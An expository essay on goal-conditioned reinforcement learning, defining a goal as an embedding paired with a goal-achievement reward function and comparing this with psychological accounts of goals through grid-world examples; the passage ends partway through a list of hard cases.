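# What it means for a reinforcement-learning agent to have a goal: goal embeddings and goal-achievement reward functions

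## Reinforcement learning with one reward and with many goals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or robot, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Researchers have used this method to train agents to play chess, Go and video games, and to steer balloons through the stratosphere.

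People who work with reinforcement-learning agents often say that an agent has a goal, such as leaving a maze or winning a game, but it is less clear what in the mathematics corresponds to that goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that choose their own goals, proposes that a goal is a compact code for what the agent pursues, paired with a function that scores progress towards it. This definition has roots in psychology and builds on an older formalism, with one change.

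### The Markov decision process

Like most of the field, Colas and colleagues describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP, with five parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \rho_0, R\}$$

A 3 by 3 grid can illustrate these parts. Its cells have coordinates (x, y), with (1,1) at the bottom left. One wall separates (1,1) from (1,2), and another separates (2,1) from (2,2).

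```
(1,3)   (2,3)   (3,3)

(1,2)   (2,2)   (3,2)
-----   -----
(1,1)   (2,1)   (3,1)
```

The state $s$ describes the agent's current situation. Here it is the cell the agent is in, so the set of states $\mathcal{S}$ has nine members. The set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ has five: up, down, left, right and stay. A move into a wall or off the edge leaves the agent where it was.

The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and action $a$. In this grid every action has one certain result, but in many test problems the result is random. In *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, for example, Kaelbling used a grid where a step north reached the intended square only one time in five and otherwise ended on one of that square's neighbours. Both grids are "Markov", which means that the probabilities of the next state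 depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The agent starts in a state drawn from the distribution $\rho_0$; suppose this is always (1,1). The last part, $R$, is the reward function, which assigns a number $R(s, a, s')$ to every transition. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving at (1,2) and 0 for every other transition, and that arriving there ends the run, or *episode*.

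An agent that cared only about the next reward would have no reason to prefer one first move to another here, because no single move from (1,1) earns anything. What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

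A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. When no policy is named, "the value of a state" usually means its value under an optimal policy.

The cells (1,1) and (1,2) touch, but the wall forces a detour. The shortest route runs (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (3,2), (2,2), (1,2), which is five moves. The rewards along it are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the last of them carries a discount of $\gamma^4$, so

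$$V(1,1) = 0.9^4 = 0.656.$$

Working backwards from the goal gives the same figure. The cell (2,2) is one move from the goal and has value 1. Each earlier cell on the path has 0.9 times the value of the next: 0.9 for (3,2), 0.81 for (3,1), 0.729 for (2,1) and 0.656 for (1,1). This recursion is the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. Most learning algorithms in the field use it. A worse policy gives the same cell a lower value. If the agent waits one step before setting out, (1,1) has value 0.590, and if it never moves, the value is 0.

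### Rewards without the reward function

The calculation above used the full map and the full reward function, neither of which the agent normally has. Colas and colleagues point out that a traditional agent receives rewards for the transitions it experiences but has no access to the function that produces them.

Q-learning, a classic algorithm, shows how an agent can manage on so little. It keeps a table of estimates $q(s,a)$, each one a guess at the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ that brought reward $r$, the algorithm adjusts a single entry:

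$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The formula uses only the number $r$ from the reward function. With enough visits to every state and action, the table converges to the true values.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, find it a little odd that the reward function is usually given to the agent as a black box, which it can query only about its present situation. It is reasonable to assume that an agent does not know how the world will respond to its actions. But artificial agents do not perceive reward in the world by nature, so somebody has to program the reward function. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that an agent that could read this program might learn faster. It would still have to learn how to act, because knowing that (1,2) gives a reward of 1 does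 not reveal the way around the wall.

Under this convention, the Q-learner can learn to reach a goal without storing that goal separately. Before it first reaches (1,2), every reward it has received is zero, and nothing inside it distinguishes (1,2) from any other cell. After training, it goes there every time, and an observer would say that it is heading for (1,2). But its table lists only how good each action is in each cell, so it has no separate entry for the destination that one could change from (1,2) to (3,3). If somebody moves the reward to (3,3), the agent keeps going to (1,2) until enough unrewarded trips have lowered the old values.

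### From one reward function to a family

A delivery robot needs exactly that kind of change several times an hour. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, was among the first to study agents whose goal changes while they work. The formal step is short. In place of the single reward function $R$, the problem now contains a whole set of them, $\mathcal{R}_\mathcal{G}$, with one function for each goal in a set $\mathcal{G}$:

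$$\mathcal{M} = \{\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \rho_0, \mathcal{R}_\mathcal{G}\}$$

This is the multi-goal problem. In the grid, let every cell be a possible goal. There are then nine reward functions, all of one form:

$$R_g(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) uses the same rule in its grid experiments and, as here, ends the pursuit of a goal when the agent reaches it.

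If the goal is (3,1) instead of (1,2), the agent can reach it from (1,1) in two moves. The rewards on the way are 0 and 1, so the value of (1,1) is 0.9, up from 0.656, even though the agent's position and the walls are the same. The values for the full set of goals are as follows.

| Goal | Moves needed from (1,1) | Value of (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 (stay) | 1 |
| (2,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (3,1) | 2 | 0.9 |
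| (3,2) | 3 | 0.81 |
| (2,2) or (3,3) | 4 | 0.729 |
| (1,2) or (2,3) | 5 | 0.656 |
| (1,3) | 6 | 0.590 |

So the value of being in a cell such as (1,1) depends on the goal, as does the best action. From (3,2), the best move is left if the goal is (1,2) and down if the goal is (3,1). A rule based only on the current cell cannot give the best move for both goals.

The agent therefore needs the goal as a second input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a set-up from Schaul and colleagues in which each episode begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal. The goal stays the same until the episode ends, and the agent receives it along with the current state at every step. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a set of simulated robot tasks with this set-up. For the robot arm, the extra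 input is three numbers, the coordinates where an object should end up, and success means getting the object within 5 cm of that point. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) turns the survival game Craftax into a problem with 512 goals, which range from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss.

A goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds to its actions. A walk from (1,1) to (3,1) is the same whether the agent was trying to reach (3,1) or (1,2), and only the score differs. Anyone who has access to the reward functions can therefore rescore a recorded walk for a different goal. This departs from treating the reward function as a black box. Plappert and colleagues made the reward function in their software callable with any goal because some training methods need it, and Matthews and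 colleagues likewise assume that the learner can look up the reward for every goal. Only the training procedure uses this access. The trained policy picks actions from the state and the goal, and doesn't need a reward function to do so.

In the method Kaelbling describes, the designer names the goal explicitly instead of supplying a reward. The agent estimates the expected number of steps from each cell to each goal and picks the action that makes this number smallest. In the grid, the estimate for (1,1) and goal (1,2) would settle at 5. When moves are deterministic, this estimate carries the same information as the value, since a goal $n$ moves away gives a value of $0.9^{\,n-1}$. The method works because each of these goals is a situation to reach as soon as possible. Many reward functions, such as a reward for walking fast, don't specify a situation to reach.

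### Goals and tasks

Colas and colleagues distinguish goals from tasks, though writers in this field often use the two words interchangeably. A task is a complete MDP, with its states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and reward function, while a goal specifies only the reward function. Multi-task reinforcement learning covers any collection of MDPs, and the multi-goal problem is the special case in which the MDPs differ only in their reward functions.

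In the grid, removing the wall between (1,1) and (1,2) changes the task but not the goal. The goal is still to reach (1,2), and the reward function is the same, but the agent can now get there from (1,1) in one move, so the value of (1,1) rises from 0.656 to 1. A state's value therefore depends on the task, not just the goal. A low value may mean that the goal is far away or that something blocks the way, and the reward function doesn't indicate which.

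Other papers use "task" and "goal" more loosely. Matthews and colleagues remark that some researchers call their goal-conditioned setting multi-task learning. In *Solving Compositional Reinforcement Learning Problems via Task Reduction* (2021), a task is a starting state together with a goal, so going to (1,2) from (1,1) and going there from (3,3) are two tasks with one goal. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "task" for whatever selects the reward function, and keeps "goal" for the narrower case where the reward depends on the distance to a target state. These differences are more in vocabulary than in substance, but they make it easy to misread a result about tasks as one about goals, or the reverse.

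The claim that goals change only the reward needs qualifying, because a goal can also determine when the episode ends. In the grid, the episode stops when the agent arrives, so a different goal means a different stopping point. In other tasks, the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. *A tale of two goals* (2025) contrasts a maze, where the agent is done once it gets to the right place, with balancing a pole, where the agent has to hold the goal state until time runs out. If the grid worked like the pole, an agent at (1,2) could choose "stay" and earn 1 at every step for ever. The rewards from arrival onwards would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the value of (1,1) would be 6.56 instead of 0.656. The best route would be the same, but the agent's goal would be to stay at (1,2) rather than just to reach it.

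*Solving Compositional Reinforcement Learning Problems via Task Reduction* treats the stopping rule as a small goal-dependent part of the transitions. Schaul and colleagues instead attach it to the goal, as a discount factor that drops to zero in the goal state, so rewards after arrival don't count. Their choice is more convenient for the grid because the map and the moves then stay the same for all nine goals.

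None of this requires a new kind of mathematics. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on robot training, spells out how to turn the multi-goal problem back into an ordinary one. Count the goal as part of the state, so that the state becomes a pair $(s, g)$, and let the transitions change $s$ as before while $g$ stays as it is:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}\big((s',g') \mid (s,g),a\big) = \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{g'=g\}$$

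The last factor is 1 if the goal is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The grid then has 81 states instead of nine, and a single reward function, which gives 1 whenever the agent's cell matches the goal cell. The multi-goal agent can therefore be seen as a standard agent with one more sensor, whose reading stays constant during an episode. In the usual version of the problem, engineers list the goals, write the function that scores each one, and decide which goal the sensor will show. What must we add to this setup before it is right to say that the agent has a goal?

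## The psychological concept of a goal

Psychologists have studied goals for about a century, often without defining the word. When Elliot and Fryer reviewed the field in a 2008 handbook chapter, they found no agreed definition, so they put one together from features they found in the literature. Ramnerö and Törneke (2014) quote it at length in *On Having a Goal*. It defines a goal as a "cognitive representation" of something that lies ahead, which Elliot and Fryer call the "future object". The organism must also be "committed" to a response to this object, which is to "approach or avoid" it. Elliot and Fryer add that goal-directed behaviour is proactive, meaning that the organism uses an image of the future to guide what it does now, instead of simply responding to a stimulus. They also claim that this image causally influences the organism's behaviour.

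In *Goal Representation and Reflection*, Cheung (2025) still found no consistent definition of a goal in psychology and adopted this one, replacing "future object" with "end state". Colas and colleagues carried the same definition over to reinforcement learning.

### What the definition includes and excludes

A rat runs through a maze to a box of food. B. F. Skinner, a behaviourist, would explain this by stimuli and past consequences instead of thoughts, and he called the food the rat's goal. According to Gollwitzer, Barry and Oettingen (2011), in *Needs and Incentives as Sources of Goals*, whether something was a goal in this sense depended only on whether the investigator described the behaviour by reference to it. For Elliot and Fryer, the goal is instead the rat's *representation* of the food, if it has one. Ramnerö and Törneke follow the psychologist Gallistel in defining a representation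 as a system of symbols that matches some part of the environment in structure, and that the organism uses to make decisions in anticipation of events there.

This makes goals harder to detect. The behaviourists relied on observable signs, and Gollwitzer mentions two of them in *The history of the concept of goals*: the animal persists, and it takes another route when something blocks the first. These signs are evidence of a representation, but they don't prove there is one. The trained Q-learner on the grid also looks persistent, although it stores no destination.

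The "future object" can be an outcome or an activity as well as a thing. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* (Swann, Buchan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that include getting over an injury, completing a marathon and going to the gym regularly. The object can also be something that no single act achieves and that nobody achieves completely. *The Goal Concept* (Gollwitzer, 2018) discusses people who want to be a great father, scientist or pianist.

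Elliot and Fryer also say that a goal represents something possible. World peace has never existed, and Ramnerö and Törneke see no realistic prospect of it, but they point out that it may still inspire people to do great things. It meets the condition if "possible" only means that it could conceivably happen. But people have also pursued the impossible. For centuries, mathematicians tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, until Lindemann proved in 1882 that this can't be done. It would be odd to say they had no goal. Surely a person only needs to believe the thing is possible, and the requirement of commitment may already cover that. Gollwitzer's encyclopedia entry *Goals* (2000) describes how people commit strongly to a desired future when they think it is feasible, and how their commitment weakens when they don't.

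Commitment also separates a goal from a wish. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango but has none left and isn't willing to go shopping. She can picture the mango, and eating one is a possible future event, but she isn't committed to getting one, so she doesn't have a goal in Elliot and Fryer's sense. Gollwitzer and Moskowitz explain in *Goal Effects on Action and Cognition* that most wishes never become goals because people's needs and motives produce more wishes than anyone could fulfil. People therefore weigh up how attractive and feasible each wish is. In the Rubicon model, a theory of how people choose and pursue goals, deciding to pursue a wish turns it into a binding goal.

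Psychologists disagree about how much commitment having a goal takes. Gollwitzer's encyclopedia entry treats a person's goal and a person's intention as the same thing. Swann and colleagues also require the person to be willing to put feeling, thought and behaviour into achieving it. Someone who sincerely resolves to start running, but would give up at the first inconvenience, has a goal by Gollwitzer's standard but not by Swann and colleagues'. Gollwitzer reports that the strength of people's intentions correlates with attainment at only about 0.30, and so accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in attainment. Failing to start running is therefore weak evidence that the person never had the goal.

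The definition includes "or avoid" because people can also commit to preventing something. Pursuing success and avoiding failure can lead to different behaviour, even though one could redescribe "not failing the exam" as "passing the exam" to fit Swann and colleagues' definition of a goal as the representation of a *desirable* future state. Gollwitzer, Barry and Oettingen describe Atkinson's work on how people choose between tasks of different difficulty. People who hope for the pride of success tend to choose tasks of medium difficulty, from which they learn most about their ability. People who dread the shame of failure choose either very easy tasks, where they are unlikely to fail, or very hard ones, where failure is easy to excuse. An observer who knew only that both groups wanted to do well could not predict this difference.

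A reflex is a clear example of behaviour without a goal. When a puff of air hits the eye, the person blinks without representing the future. The blink protects the eye, and Castelfranchi (2016), in *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge*, calls this kind of useful result a *function*. This function helps explain why the reflex exists, but the person doesn't need to represent it to blink.

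It is less clear whether an unconscious aim counts as a goal. Suppose a man keeps steering conversations towards his own achievements and sincerely denies that he wants to impress anyone. Elliot and Fryer's definition doesn't mention awareness, so he could have the goal of impressing people without knowing it. Cheung reads the definition more narrowly and counts only goals that people are aware of. Gollwitzer, Barry and Oettingen treat the matter as an open research question and discuss some related evidence. Psychologists have measured people's explicit motive to achieve through questionnaires, and their implicit motive, which they can't easily report, through the stories they make up about ambiguous pictures. The two scores are largely unrelated. In a study by Brunstein and Maier, the implicit motive predicted how fast people responded in a task, while the explicit motive predicted whether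 they chose to continue with it. This shows that motives outside awareness can affect behaviour. But a motive is a lasting preference for a kind of reward, not a representation of a particular outcome, so the finding makes unconscious goals plausible without establishing that they exist. It is also unclear how the man could be committed to impressing people, because in the Rubicon model commitment comes from a decision, and he doesn't seem to have made one.

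### Needs, incentives, desires and habits

Early motivation theory managed without goals in Elliot and Fryer's sense. Gollwitzer, Barry and Oettingen begin their history of the concept with Clark Hull, who tried to predict how strongly an animal would tend to make a given response, such as running towards a food box. In 1943 he multiplied habit strength, $H$, by drive, $D$, which he measured in hours without food. He later added a third factor for the incentive, $K$, which reflects the amount and quality of the food:

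$$E = H \times D \times K$$

Kenneth Spence preferred to add the incentive to the drive:

$$E = H \times (D + K)$$

The two formulas differ when an animal has just eaten and $D = 0$. Hull's formula then gives a tendency of zero however good the food is, while Spence's gives $H \times K$, so an animal that isn't hungry may still run for something tasty. Neither formula has a term for what the animal is trying to do. *Motivation* (Gollwitzer, 2015) describes Hull's drive as "general" and "content-free", meaning that it affects how hard the animal works but not what it works for.

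A hiker with a sandwich in her rucksack shows how the terms differ. Her *need* is her body's lack of food, the *incentive* is the sandwich, and her *desire* is the pull she feels when she imagines eating it. Reaching into the rucksack at every stop because she always does is a *habit*. She has a *goal* when she decides to eat at the summit and keeps to this decision on the way up. The goal may come from the need, and Gollwitzer and Moskowitz cite the psychologist Nuttin's view that goals are needs that a person has spelled out and developed in thought. But one need can lead to many goals. In Gollwitzer's encyclopedia entry, for example, a person who needs approval may aim to be popular with friends, and may throw a party for that purpose.

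Goals can also exist without desire. For Castelfranchi, a desire in the strict sense involves imagining something pleasant and getting a foretaste of the pleasure, and only some goals begin that way. Castelfranchi gives the example of turning off a light, which can be an important goal even though success brings no particular pleasure. Some goals are unpleasant duties.

Gollwitzer, Barry and Oettingen write that psychologists added the concept of a goal to those of needs, incentives and habits because it helped predict which of several possible responses a person would choose, and how determined the person would be. The concept also separates the content of a goal from the behaviour that serves it. For example, a person who wants to get to know someone attractive could start a conversation, ask a friend for an introduction or join the same club. A theory of habits would treat these as three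 separate responses, but their shared goal can explain why the person switches from one to another when the first fails.

The contrast with habit is not always sharp. Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, distinguish action from learned habits and simple stimulus-response links. But people can create such links on purpose. In *The Goal Concept*, Gollwitzer describes a student who wants a good grade and plans to sit down at their desk if they wake up to a quiet Saturday morning. If-then plans like this make people respond quickly and almost automatically to the situation. In one experiment, they worked even when the researchers showed the cue too briefly for people to notice it consciously. The response is then as reactive as a habit, but the person set it up in advance to serve a goal, so whether behaviour is proactive can depend on how it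 came about as well as on what happens in the moment.

### The behaviourist objection

Elliot and Fryer's claim that the image of the future has a causal influence on behaviour is the most controversial part of their account. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) describes the apparent conflict. In the behaviourists' picture, stimuli trigger actions, and actions produce outcomes. In everyday experience, it often seems to be the other way round, with the outcome we want determining what we do. Skinner's example is a person looking for his glasses. With Ramnerö and Törneke's additions, the behaviourist argument about this person goes as follows:

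1. A cause comes before its effect.
2. Finding the glasses comes after the search, and may never happen.
3. So finding the glasses cannot be the cause of the search.
4. A mental representation of finding them cannot be the cause either. A representation has to represent something, and the future doesn't yet have any properties to represent.
5. What does come before the search is the person's past, in which searching like this led to finding things. Researchers can study and influence such consequences, unlike a mental image.
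6. So "I am looking for my glasses" is shorthand for facts about the person's past.

Skinner offered two translations of the sentence. One is that when the person has done this before, he has found his glasses, and the other is that he has lost his glasses and will stop what he is doing when he finds them. The first refers only to the past, as the argument requires. The second still mentions an event that hasn't happened, as the condition for stopping, so it is not obvious that this translation gets rid of the goal.

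William Baum, a later behaviourist, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He regarded the goal as part of the activity. Walking to the city centre and walking to the beach are different activities, even if the steps look the same at first, and "to the city centre" describes which one the person is doing. If the goal is a feature of the walking, it can't also be a separate cause of the walking.

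Ramnerö and Törneke contributed step 4, the step that a defender of goals has to answer. They ask what a goal could *re*-present when its object has never been present, and suggest "pre-presentation" as a better word. They also ask how anyone could call a goal realistic or unrealistic, since there is no future fact to check it against.

### Present representations of possible futures

In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past*, Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) answer the worry about causation. A representation that the person has now guides the search, so nothing has to act backwards in time. In its simplest form, this representation is a conditional, such as "if I look under the newspaper, I will find my glasses". The person comes up with several of these conditionals, evaluates them and acts on the result. This account is consistent with steps 1 to 3.

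Such a representation can be about an outcome that doesn't exist yet, just as an architect's plan specifies a house that hasn't been built. When the builders have finished, anyone can compare the house with the plan, and a person can likewise compare an outcome with the goal she had in mind. She can also judge in advance whether the goal is realistic, from what she knows about her abilities and the obstacles. Ramnerö and Törneke are right that this evidence comes from the past and present, but so does the evidence for any prediction, and people still distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

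The reply doesn't depend on free will or conscious choice. *Prospection by Any Other Name?* (2013), a response to Seligman and colleagues, accepts that thinking about the future is important but argues that it fits with deterministic theories, including theories of automatic behaviour. The reply is also compatible with the past mattering. The person probably looks under the newspaper because that has worked before. But step 6 doesn't follow from step 5, because past experience may affect the search by shaping the representation that guides it. One way to test whether it does so in a given case is to make an outcome less valuable and see whether the behaviour that produces it drops at once.

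Ramnerö and Törneke concede several weaknesses in the older behaviourist accounts. The most serious concerns goals like world peace. If talk of goals is shorthand for past consequences, a person who works for world peace must have experienced it, or something like it, as a consequence of earlier behaviour, and nobody has. Ramnerö and Törneke also note that people can talk about walking to the city centre without going, and that someone who does want to go there can choose between several routes.

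Ramnerö and Törneke cite research on goal setting by O'Hora and Maglieri, who point out that performance improves as goals get harder, whether or not people reach them. This also conflicts with one behaviourist theory, which treats a stated goal as a signal that reward is likely if the person makes the right response. On that theory, people should put less effort into harder goals, because success is less likely.

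Ramnerö and Törneke therefore propose a different behaviourist account, in which goal-directed behaviour is behaviour influenced by goal *statements*, spoken aloud or silently. A man who hears that his glasses are in a pot of mashed potatoes may dig through the potatoes, although he has never found his glasses that way before. This is possible because people learn to use relational words such as "better" and "later". Someone who has enjoyed Scottish whisky and hears that Japanese whisky is better may be drawn to Japanese whisky without having tasted it. Similarly, a sentence about world peace can influence a person who has never experienced it.

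This handles the world peace example, but it also brings the two sides closer. The account now includes a present event, possibly a silent one, that concerns an outcome the person has never experienced and changes what the person does. Seligman and colleagues would call that event a representation of a possible future. The main remaining difference is that Ramnerö and Törneke's account depends on language. A rat that takes a detour to reach food could have a goal in Elliot and Fryer's sense, but not in Ramnerö and Törneke's.

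### Goals as beliefs put to another use

Castelfranchi accepts that goals are representations and that they can guide action, but holds that they are the same kind of representation as beliefs. The difference is in how the agent uses them. A mental picture of a tidy room can serve as a belief about how the room is now, or as a goal for how it should be. Castelfranchi argues that an agent must be able to tell when it has achieved a goal, that it does this by checking whether the goal matches its beliefs, and that the two could not match if they were different kinds of representation.

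Castelfranchi also denies that a goal has to be pursued. We are sad when our mother dies and happy when she kisses us, even if we did nothing to prevent her death or bring about the kiss. Castelfranchi takes these feelings to show that we had goals that the events frustrated or fulfilled. Elliot and Fryer would have to call these goals wishes, because we had not committed to act on them.

Part of this disagreement is about words, since Castelfranchi's "goal" covers much of what Gollwitzer calls a wish. But they also disagree about what commitment does. In the Rubicon model, commitment turns a wish into a goal. For Castelfranchi, the representation was already a goal because the agent was using it as a standard for judging outcomes, and deciding to pursue it only adds another use.

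The robot arm in Plappert and colleagues' experiments is a simple example of using the same kind of representation for both a current state and a goal. The object's current position and its target position each consist of three coordinates, so one could swap them without changing the format. The target is the goal because the reward function scores the object's position against it and the policy has learned to move the object towards it.

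## A goal as an embedding paired with a reward function

Colas and colleagues treat a target, such as the robot arm's three coordinates, and the function that scores progress towards it as a single goal:

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

The *goal embedding* $z_g$ is a compact code that tells the agent which goal it is pursuing. The *goal-achievement function* $R_g$ scores states or transitions by progress towards that goal. The functions for different goals usually have the same form, so one *goal-conditioned reward function* $R_\mathcal{G}$ can replace them all by taking the embedding as an extra input:

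$$R_g(\cdot) = R_\mathcal{G}(\cdot \mid z_g)$$

The dot stands for whatever the function scores, such as a transition $(s, a, s')$. In the grid, the goal of reaching (1,2) is the pair

$$z_g = (1,2), \qquad R_g(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = (1,2) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the shared function gives 1 whenever $s'$ equals the embedding. With (3,3) as its input, the same function scores progress towards (3,3). Coordinates are only one possible code. The designer could number the cells from 1 to 9 instead, as long as $R_\mathcal{G}$ matched the numbers to the right cells.

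### Why a goal needs both parts

Colas and colleagues argue that an agent must be able to represent its goal compactly and to assess its progress towards it. The embedding is the compact representation, and the goal-achievement function measures progress.

The grid shows why neither part is enough. The code (1,2) identifies a cell but doesn't specify what the agent should do about it. If $R_\mathcal{G}$ gave −1 for entering the coded cell, the same code would mean "keep out of (1,2)". The reward function alone would specify what to do, but it is an awkward input for a policy. Written out in full, it is a list of 45 numbers, one for each of the five actions in each of the nine cells, while the embedding is only two numbers.

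People may do something similar. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes that a person with a new goal builds a reward function for it in working memory, then with repetition compresses it into a short rule containing only what is needed to recognise success, such as "all goal images are purple". In this account, the person also uses the rule to score outcomes, so the goal representation and the reward function may be less separate in people than in the formula.

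The pair is also partly redundant, because the embedding determines $R_g$ once the designer has fixed $R_\mathcal{G}$. Many papers therefore call the embedding "the goal". This is harmless as long as readers know which reward function goes with the embedding.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

Colas and colleagues write that two functions give an embedding its meaning. The goal-achievement function describes what the world looks like when the agent has achieved the goal, and the policy describes what the agent needs to do to achieve it. In the grid, only the policy has to account for the walls.

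A goal together with a policy for reaching it is a *skill*. One goal can belong to several skills. For example, an agent can get from (1,1) to (1,3) in six moves through either (3,3) or (2,2). *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) also requires the policy to optimise the return for its goal. An untrained agent that receives the code (1,2) therefore has a goal but not yet a skill.

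In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. On their account, rewards are like words, and what they express is a ranking of policies from better to worse. They would therefore reject the idea that the reward function supplies a goal's meaning. If the reward for reaching (1,2) were 7 instead of 1, the value of (1,1) would rise from 0.656 to 4.59, but the ranking of policies would not change. Read literally, Colas and colleagues' definition counts these as two goals because the reward functions differ, but by Abel and Ho's standard they mean the same thing.

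Abel and Ho's view is closer to ordinary usage, but it is still useful to keep track of how a goal is stated. In their example, a person who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. The two goals call for much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan for because thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

### From the psychological definition to the formal one

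Colas and colleagues present their pair as a version of Elliot and Fryer's definition. The table matches the parts.

| Elliot and Fryer | Formal counterpart | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "cognitive representation" | The embedding, together with its reward function | Any compact code will do, even an arbitrary number |
| "future object" | Constraints on one or more consecutive states, or cumulative reward | The object may be a score to increase instead of a situation to bring about |
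| "organism" | A learning agent | Computer programs qualify |
| "committed" | The influence of the embedding on behaviour | The agent need not decide on the goal or resist giving it up |
| "approach" | Maximise cumulative reward | Success becomes a matter of degree |
| "or avoid" | Penalties, or constraints that rule states out | The survey's main text keeps these words, but its box of definitions drops them |

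Colas and colleagues translate the "future object" in two ways. They describe a goal as a set of constraints that the agent tries to respect, which can be as strict as a single target state or as loose as "find a red object or a wooden one". They also compare approaching a future object to maximising future reward. The two translations agree for the goal of reaching (1,2), but not for the goal of walking as fast as possible, where the agent can always earn more reward by walking faster and never satisfies a final constraint.

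This definition captures commitment least well of the features psychologists attribute to goals. In psychology, commitment distinguishes a goal from a wish. A goal-conditioned agent has no wishes to choose among, and in the usual set-up its goal stays the same during an episode because the software keeps giving it the same embedding.

Dropping "or avoid" affects the wording more than the mathematics, since a reward of −1 for entering (2,2) can express avoidance. But the formalism blurs the distinction psychologists draw between seeking success and avoiding failure. Suppose a student can choose between exams and has probability $p$ of passing a given one. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the expected reward is $p$. If passing earns 0 and failing earns −1, it is $p - 1$. Under either rule, the agent would choose the exam with the highest $p$. In Atkinson's research, however, people who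 sought success and people who avoided failure made different choices. To reproduce their behaviour, the designer would have to make the reward depend on the exam's difficulty as well as the result.

### Four hard cases

The Q-learner has a reward function but no embedding, so under Colas and colleagues' definition it has no goal, even when it walks to (1,2) every time. Their wording is not quite consistent, though, since they also write that traditional agents "only need to learn to achieve goals". Other researchers would say it does have a goal. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines goals by the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising some cumulative reward. On this view, the preferences behind the reward can come from either the agent or its designer. Elliot and Fryer, however, require the organism itself to have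 the representation.

Suppose someone trains nine Q-learners, one for each cell, and adds a switch that selects which one is in control. Colas and colleagues count an ensemble like this as a goal-conditioned policy, with the switch position as the embedding. By their definition, adding the switch creates nine goals where there were none. Each Q-learner works exactly as before, but a user can now change the destination without retraining.

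A thermostat is harder to exclude from this definition. If its set point is 20 °C, one can write $z_g = 20$ and $R_g = -|T - 20|$, where $T$ is the room temperature. Turning the dial changes $z_g$, and the thermostat's behaviour changes to match. The thermostat doesn't learn, but that alone doesn't seem enough to exclude it, because a robot that stops learning after training doesn't lose its goals.

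Colas and colleagues follow Elliot and Fryer in holding that goal-conditioned behaviour is proactive, not reactive, which looks like a better reason to exclude the thermostat. A trained policy, like a thermostat, just maps the current state and goal to an action, but its training has built later consequences into that mapping. On the way from (1,1) to (1,2), the grid agent first moves from one cell away from the goal to three, because the detour lets it reach the goal later. A simple thermostat never lets the room get colder now in order to warm it later. But this is a difference between two policies, and the pair $(z_g, R_g)$ doesn't include the policy.

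Abel and Ho suggest a stricter test, which is whether an agent can combine its goals with new knowledge about the world. They regard this as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. A thermostat fails because it can't use the information that a window is open. A grid agent whose only inputs are its cell and its goal also fails. If someone removes the wall below (1,2), the agent will keep taking the detour until it is trained further.

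The third case is a pair of agents for Atari video games. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, added a bonus for novelty to the reward from the game:

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta_i\, r^i_t$$

Here $r^e$ is the game's reward, $r^i$ is the novelty bonus, and $\beta_i$ sets the weight of the bonus. The network receives a code for $\beta_i$ and learns a different behaviour for each value. When $\beta_i = 0$, it learns to maximise only the game's reward. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) used 32 codes, each of which also set the discount factor. *Never Give Up* picked a code at random for each episode, while *Agent57* used an algorithm that learned which codes led to high game scores. *Agent57* was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games.

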